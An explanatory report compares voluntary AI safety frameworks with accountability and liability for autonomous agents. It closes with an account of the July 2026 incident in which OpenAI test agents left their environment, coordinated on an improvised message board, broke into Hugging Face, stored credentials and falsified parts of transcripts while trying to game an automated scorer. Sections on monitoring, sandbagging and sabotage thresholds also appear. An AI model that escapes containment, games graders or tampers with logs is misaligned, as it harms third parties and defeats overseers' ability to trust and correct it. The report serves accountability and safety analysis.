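# Accountability Mechanisms versus Voluntary Safety Frameworks for Autonomous AI Agents

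## What is the disagreement about?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as browsers, code and accounts. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, make purchases and update databases, often without a person checking each step. People disagree about what should mainly govern agents once they are in use. Some would rely on safety rules that AI companies write and adopt voluntarily. Others want trustworthy records of what each agent did and laws that determine who is responsible for any damage.

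The question matters more as humans supervise agents less closely. Chris Painter, who heads METR, a nonprofit that studies the most capable AI models, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents can now finish tasks that take human experts days. He also warned that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies therefore use AI systems to watch other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

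### An agent, a chatbot and an email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary office task as its main example, in which a company has to send a customer an email. If the company uses a chatbot, the chatbot only writes the draft. An employee looks up the customer's record, pastes the relevant lines into a chat window, asks for the draft, reads it and presses send.

An AI agent logs in to a company's customer database, queries an outside service for a missing detail, then writes an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. Quite possibly nobody at the company reads the email before it goes out. The next day the recipient complains that it disclosed information it should not have.

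The agent held credentials, so it could send a bad draft without anyone's help. It worked in several steps, so an error in the database lookup could carry through to the end. It also changed something outside the conversation, and nobody can reliably recall an email once it reaches a stranger's inbox. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, makes the general point that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly.

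There is no agreed definition of an agent, and the line between agents and chatbots is blurry. For their survey, Staufer and colleagues included only systems that could make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, had write access to a computer, could handle vague instructions and could work with little oversight. Autonomy varies a lot even among these systems, and sometimes within one product. A business that sets up an agent on HubSpot's Breeze platform makes most of the choices at the design stage, but once the agent is running, a change in a database can trigger it, and it can act without anyone's approval.

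Several parties had a role in the email. The *developer* trains the model. The *vendor* builds the model into an agent product and sells it. The *deployer*, here the company whose customer complained, gives the agent its access and tasks. The *user* is the employee the agent acted for. The person harmed may be none of these, and may never have agreed to anyone's terms.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the model inside ChatGPT Agent and also sells the product. But most vendors in the survey build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so knowledge of the system is split among several parties. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which its customers will use Breeze, and those customers cannot inspect the underlying model. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, uses the legal term "many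 hands" problem for this situation, in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that an injured person may struggle to prove that any one of them caused it.

The outsider is in the worst position and may not even know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing an agent's involvement by default for 21 of the 30 agents. An August 2026 opinion piece in Observer imagines a patient who receives the wrong medicine after one agent helps with the diagnosis, another writes the prescription and a third dispenses it. In this scenario, each company has at best a log of its own part, none has a record of what passed between them, and the blame falls on whichever company the patient can see.

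### Two approaches

A *voluntary safety framework* is a set of rules that a company publishes for testing and safeguarding its AI to prevent harm, though no law requires it to adopt them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, staff test a model for certain dangerous capabilities before release. The company commits to withholding any model that crosses its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company makes these decisions itself, and makes the important ones before anyone outside has used the model.

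The accountability approach instead starts after the email has been sent. Somebody has to find out what happened, whether it broke a rule, and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. *Accountability* is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. *Auditability* is a property of the system, which has to produce and preserve enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. *Auditing* is using that evidence to reconstruct and judge what the system did.

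A system can undergo an audit without being auditable, because its records may not be enough to determine whether it complied. Suppose an agent tried to send an email, a policy check blocked it, the agent rewrote the message, and a human approved the second version. If the log shows only a database query and a sent email, even a diligent auditor could not distinguish a clean run from one that got round the check. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule: comply, violate, or undecidable from the record. One missing field in the log's design can make a whole class of rules undecidable, however many events the log contains.

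They conclude that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is close to true by definition, since they define accountability as just reaching a verdict from evidence. As a claim about law, it seems a little too strong. Some activities carry *strict liability*, which is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. If such a rule covered the email, the customer could in principle win by showing the email and the loss, without a log. The log would still matter afterwards, when the deployer and the vendor argued over who should bear the cost.

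Even a perfect record does not compensate anyone for harm. As senators and lawyers use the word, accountability therefore also includes *liability*, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, which Nian and colleagues mostly do not discuss. In this fuller sense, accountability is the ability to establish whether conduct met the rules and to make someone answer for it.

### Two contrasts that people run together

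The debate over voluntary frameworks and accountability mixes up two questions. One is whether the company chooses the rule or the law imposes it. The other is whether the measure works before or after the harm. There are four possible combinations, but participants usually mention only two.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Company safety frameworks; industry pledges | Logs that a deployer keeps by choice; incident reports that a company publishes by choice |
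| **Binding** | Safety rules in law; licensing | Lawsuits for compensation; legal penalties |

Governments have put much of their effort into the bottom-left box. Binding safety rules can closely resemble the companies' own frameworks, but companies may not drop them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its safety practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and OpenAI describes some of its internal practices as going beyond what current law requires. So a practice can move down from the top row without changing much in content.

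Licensing goes further by barring anyone from putting a product into use until an authority has approved it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for self-driving cars. Interface noted in April 2025 that AI agents had no comparable system, and that without official approval to rely on, users have to take more care in choosing an agent and developers have to document more clearly what their agents can safely do.

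The categories overlap. A legal duty to keep logs applies before any harm occurs, but the logs become useful afterwards. Liability comes after the harm, but a company that expects to be sued has a reason to be careful earlier. Interface argues that if the law held the most autonomous agents to a higher standard, developers might prefer designs that ask the user to approve a payment. Mechanisms from different categories can also be combined. The British scheme for self-driving cars uses approval in advance, liability for manufacturers, and compulsory insurance that pays victims quickly. When Interface wrote, these cars were not yet in use on British roads, so it was still unknown how well the combination works.

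It helps to keep the contrasts apart because an argument about one is often used to settle the other. At the September hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the companies' latest pledge because they could choose to stop being "morally bound". That is an argument for moving down the table, and it supports licensing as much as lawsuits. Observer's piece objects instead that a developer's tests show how a model performed under test conditions, not how the system behaves with a particular company's customers and data. That is mostly an argument for moving right, towards evidence from agents at work, and a deployer could act on it immediately without any new law.

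### Different harms

The two approaches were also developed for different kinds of harm. OpenAI's framework covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Its main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms through other safety measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls its "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", covers harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. For other concerns, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

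The leaked customer email is far below that bar, and so is nearly every harm in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Its examples include an agent that books appointments on the wrong date, writes flawed code, acts without a required approval, picks suppliers unfairly, reveals trade secrets or deletes a company's production codebase. The framework does not include how often each type of harm happens, but businesses and courts already deal with losses of this sort.

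Ordinary harms, which involve nothing like a chemical weapon, can still affect many people. A law-firm article on Mondaq describes a federal case in California over software that scores and ranks job applicants and allegedly disadvantages older people. Hundreds of millions of people may be eligible to join the claim. The software is a recommendation system and may not strictly be an agent, but the same complaint would apply to an agent that screened applicants.

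Staufer and colleagues found the same split in what companies publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report tests for catastrophic risk, autonomy and misuse, while vendors of business agents treat safety mainly as data security and compliance certificates. Half of the 30 agents had a reference to some AI safety framework, but only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. The survey used public information and correspondence with companies, so it would miss unpublished testing. Still, a framework can work exactly as its developer intended and do nothing for the person who received the wrong email, because the problem may have come from the permissions the deployer granted.

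The same mismatch counts against relying on liability alone. One of OpenAI's criteria for its main categories is that the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Compensation does little about such harm, because a court cannot restore thousands of lives and few companies could pay a judgment of hundreds of billions of dollars. People who argue that lawsuits come too late and people who argue that frameworks ignore real victims may both be right, because they have different kinds of disaster in mind. Some events have features of both kinds. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Cyberattacks are squarely a framework subject, but this one also had an identifiable victim.

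### Who holds which position

The best short case for leading with voluntary frameworks is that the worst harms have to be stopped in advance, the developer is the one who has the model before release, and the methods for testing it change too fast for legislation. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, a pace a legislature would find hard to match. Interface also reports a worry that stricter liability could deter smaller firms, though it notes that conclusive evidence is limited.

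The White House holds this position most firmly. On the day six AI firms signed a voluntary White House accord, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies that write the frameworks hold the position less firmly. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers, because a careful company that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both pushed for government guardrails. However, Anthropic describes binding review of safety arguments, which is a move down in the table above but not to the right.

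The case for accountability starts from the fact that a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself, and an injured outsider cannot enforce that promise while it stands. Tests before release will miss some problems, so someone should be able to find out what the agent did, and someone should have to pay for the harm. Senator Josh Hawley told the September hearing that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers, who must pay for harm caused by their faulty products. Nian and colleagues make the technical argument. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents, connects it to the legal argument through a duty to preserve tamper-evident records (ones in which any later change can be detected) of instructions, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

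Those on this side disagree about who should be held accountable. Hawley places responsibility first on the companies that build the agents. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and Observer's piece argues that each of those organisations should have a named person with the authority to shut the system down. *Acting with AI* assigns the duty to keep records to the developer or the deployer, whichever controls the logging. Interface would place responsibility largely on the user while the user can still steer the agent, and shift it towards the developer as the agent becomes more autonomous and the user loses that control.

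## What do voluntary safety frameworks promise, and have companies kept to them?

The developers of the most capable AI models wrote most of the rules those models must meet before release. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from oversight of sentencing software in US courts to EU law. He includes the developers' voluntary commitments because they are the rules actually in use for the most capable models, although he considers their design the weakest of the six. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

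### From a dangerous capability to a precaution

A framework is basically a company's promise to take certain precautions before going further if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* follows this pattern most plainly, for example in how it handles cyberattacks.

A company starts by choosing which dangers to track. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can measure it and trace a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021. Political persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI removed it from the framework in April 2025 and now handles it through other policies.

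It then sets thresholds. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity when it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

Next, staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals. They treat the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools could later get more out of it. If doubt remains, experts can investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the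 scores alongside other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's promise to hold back a release applies at the High threshold and above. At Critical, OpenAI also commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

The testing step is probably the least reliable. Rost points out that recent models can tell when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model may not reveal what it would do in normal use. In its framework, OpenAI calls one version of this problem "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test than under real conditions. OpenAI's answer is to find a testing method that overcomes it or to assume the worst plausible score.

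Anthropic's policy once had a similar structure, with numbered safety levels and a list of controls for each. The company came to think such lists were too rigid for future models. The policy's current version, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access and capacity for subterfuge to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth covers AI that can automate research or dramatically speed it up.

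For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. The two differ greatly for AI that automates research. Anthropic thinks a developer of such AI should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make anyone, even someone backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, test its models' behaviour systematically, improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards, and publish findings.

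Anthropic publishes those findings in Risk Reports, which it promises every three to six months. Each report has to assess the overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy does not name a level of risk at which Anthropic would always stop. If Anthropic has built a highly capable model, it promises to delay development when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other situations, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

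Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to OpenAI's. Under the September 2025 version, the company sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one, and reviews the argument for safety before releasing a model that has reached one.

### What the frameworks require for agents in use

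OpenAI's framework explicitly covers any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, including those used only by its own staff. A High rating in any tracked category also requires the company to report on its safeguards against a *misaligned* model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative rather than at a malicious user's request. Such safeguards might restrict the agent's permissions or have people and other AI systems monitor it.

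OpenAI's safeguards also affect its customers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its frontier models in most external settings as well as internal ones. When OpenAI introduced its Astra model in September, it warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex might have to review a flagged action. A task running through OpenAI's API would stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

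These are real constraints on agents at work, although the thresholds behind them are set for harms far more serious than a leaked email. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has a "loss of control" category, which includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its sabotage threshold. Anthropic expects it to matter first for systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, since those could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety. The company promises to describe these systems' capabilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them, in its Risk Reports. For AI that automates research, it also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by humans or AI. These logs would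 amount to an audit trail, but only for work inside Anthropic. The policy does not oblige a business that uses Claude as an agent to keep anything similar.

Developers also work on more ordinary failures. In tests that imitated web browsing and office work, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model was less prone to unauthorised transactions and data loss. But ITWeb reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to external platforms. The *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for this kind of failure, so OpenAI has not said how often an agent would have to leak data before the company held back its release.

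### The White House accord

Each company makes its own promises in its framework, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the frameworks a common outline. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", signed the accord with six companies on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

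The signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment. This includes making sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
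4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

Banks and public companies have long used much the same arrangement so that managers are not the only people who judge their own controls. A legal analysis on Mondaq describes the outside audit as the most interesting and least complete part of the accord. The accord doesn't specify auditor qualifications, a standard of independence or a testing method. A company may therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and it may keep the results private, leaving the public to take its word that it passed.

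The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. The board committee must make sure problems are fixed, but the signatories did not agree on what it must do about a serious one, such as whether it has to delay a release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that mostly welcomes the accord, asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust", and what would happen if a new laboratory that never signed became a leading developer. Vendors that build agents on another company's model also haven't signed the accord, nor have the businesses that use those agents.

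The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The case for letting companies write the rules

OpenAI's monitoring shows how quickly technical safeguards change and how much they depend on knowledge inside the company. In the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a new system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 to show that the alarm is false or pause the activity, according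 to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A legislature probably could not have specified such a system, especially by mid-August.

Cato also argues that an audit of a company's processes can find a flaw before anyone gets hurt, which a lawsuit cannot. In Cato's view, rules that apply in advance usually risk being too prescriptive, but the accord reduces that risk because companies choose their own auditors and do not have to wait for the government to license them. Cato expects the audits to help after something goes wrong as well, because a court could use them to tell recklessness from a true accident. Self-regulation would then supply some of the evidence that accountability needs, but only if the court can get the audit, and the accord does not require anyone to publish it.

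I think these arguments support having experts write rules that can be revised quickly much better than they support giving a company the final say over its own rules. The Mondaq analysis describes an arrangement in which the law would require effective controls and independent tests, and companies would work out the technical details. This would keep most of the advantages.

Companies could also submit to self-regulation by a body they do not control. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that letting the government look at a model before release helps both sides understand the risks, but that accountability also requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to check conduct against promises. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The distinction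 is still useful because "voluntary" can mean that a company chose to join a scheme or that it can change the rules whenever it likes, and most objections are to the latter.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic deserves credit for logging its changes in public, which makes its policy the easiest to follow over time. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Others loosened it:

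| Date | What Anthropic changed | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | The dangers at that level did not warrant it |
| February 2026 | Dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | One careful company cannot keep overall risk low |
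| July 2026 | Required at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, to receive fully unredacted Risk Reports | Some information had become too sensitive |

The most important change came in February 2026. In October 2024, Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version removed that language and moved protection against theft by the most capable states from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic explained that it was worried about pausing alone, which it thought would also make it lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

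On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating the work of junior researchers. Under the rules then in force, crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed both the threshold and the obligation, just as the obligation was about to apply. Anthropic had already started publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its new models, so it did not stop looking at the problem.

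Williams and Freund give the best defence of the change. Under the earlier policy, crossing a threshold had very burdensome consequences, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. The policy was also never as firm as many readers thought. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new Risk Reports. But they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the extra transparency.

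The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both judgments seem right to me. It may well be better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly, but people who relied on it are no better off. Defending the rewrite this way also means accepting the critics' main point, that a company under competitive pressure will not hold itself to a burdensome rule that its rivals ignore.

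OpenAI prepared for the same pressure. Its framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

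### When a framework cost its author something

OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is the best evidence that voluntary safety frameworks can be more than publicity. They would be little more than that if companies kept only the promises that required no sacrifice.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned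 run was on hold. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had designated as Critical.

Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. Another interruption followed in September, when a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration flaw. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). In November, OpenAI cited a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of a model it had held back to meet its safety standards.

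It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused, because OpenAI cited both the Astra results and that summer's Hugging Face breach when it explained the two-week pause. The framework's role is clearer in the partial halt of 7 August, because Astra had no part in the breach and OpenAI explicitly tied the decision to its framework.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework to the letter. The framework called for halting further development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. One could defend this by arguing that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the threshold, or that the new controls were the missing standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that the company had not worked out its response to Critical capabilities.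 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

Other evidence reflects less well on the people who apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

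OpenAI's pause is the best example of a voluntary rule that worked, but the company has concluded from it that voluntary rules by single companies are not enough. It says that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which careful companies should not have to bear alone, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have therefore proposed common standards that would require every company to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they leave open who would enforce the standards and what governments would do.

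### What outsiders can check

For Rost, accountability means that an outside body can see what a company did, make the company justify itself, and impose consequences. Most evidence about the frameworks concerns only what outsiders can see, and much of it comes from the companies.

In a fairly candid review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic listed four places in October 2024 where it had not met the policy's exact terms. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests with the safety margin it had specified. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which is plausible. It then extended the deadline it had missed and relaxed the safety margin. There was no regulator to approve these changes, though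 one might have agreed to both.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) is the most systematic comparison across companies. It grades 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero.

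A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with that score might still have good security that it does not discuss. A high score does not guarantee good security either. OpenAI ranked first, but the Hugging Face breach still happened a year later. The study is better evidence about openness than about safety, though outsiders need openness to tell whether a company has kept its word.

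Safety disclosure is worse for agents. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Customers therefore usually can't compare how safely two agents behave.

The accord has started to change this for at least one developer. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" to material that can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

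Apollo's terms give a sense of how independent the embedded evaluators are. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), calls the four assessors good picks and is glad that the work is happening, but argues that it falls short of Altman's 12 September promise to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

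These assessments go well beyond anything in the earlier studies, and they may catch serious problems before release. However, OpenAI says the first round focuses on models during training and internal use. It will not examine how agents behave once customers have given them data and permissions.

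## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach show about tracing responsibility?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own agents were involved, and it found out while trying to warn Hugging Face about leaked credentials. Responsibility should have been easy to trace, because a single company had trained the models, was running the test and had kept detailed logs.

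### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange notes on an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI notices some of this |
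| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity during a hacking test | On-call staff trace it to the agents and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload an internal server, which goes down | Security staff find signs of an administrator-level break-in |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The public, though not whose agents did it |
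| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

When the attack on Hugging Face began, some people at OpenAI had known about the message board for about six weeks. The on-call staff knew about it by 27 June. But the leaders responsible for handling the July outage did not know the board existed, or see why it mattered that agents were exchanging messages.

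Staff treated the outage as an ordinary security problem. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, reported the flaw to the server software's maker, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The clean-up erased the message board as a side effect, but the agents had made a new one by the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it was still reviewing its procedures when it published the report. The signals matter because whether a company was careless often depends on what its staff knew. Logs of the agents' activity can't establish that, so an investigator would also need the staff's messages and incident tickets to find out why a warning that reached one team wasn't passed on.

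### How the two companies made the connection

According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face had worked out by 16 July that autonomous AI agents were behind the attack, but it did not say whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity inside its own network. Staff investigated and found that the agents had been storing files in someone's account on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, the digital keys to accounts and servers. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an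 OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

The link therefore depended on evidence that each company held separately. OpenAI does not say whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the server name before the two companies spoke. Even if someone had, the name alone would not have shown whether an OpenAI employee, an intruder or an agent had carried out the attack. OpenAI's logs could show that. If OpenAI had deleted them or kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had little more than a suspicion.

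OpenAI told the public a day later, without waiting for a lawsuit or a court order, and added to its account as it learned more. By 30 July it had disclosed that the agents had also used accounts at four other services (eSecurity Planet, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026). The August report states that the agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and describes what they did there day by day.

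OpenAI also used the records to test the monitoring system it built after the breach. When it replayed the agents' recorded activity, the system raised an alert at a point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents had left the test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay favored the system because OpenAI already knew what it needed to catch. The incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet, was a fairer test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

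A court deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable care would want to know whether a practical precaution would have stopped the agents in time. Hugging Face could not have run the replay from its own records.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the researchers back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data.

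METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for the answers to their test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway.

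METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that they appeared to have run a different command. All the examples it saw were small. OpenAI, however, writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if they concern different records or different attempts, but an outside reader cannot check.

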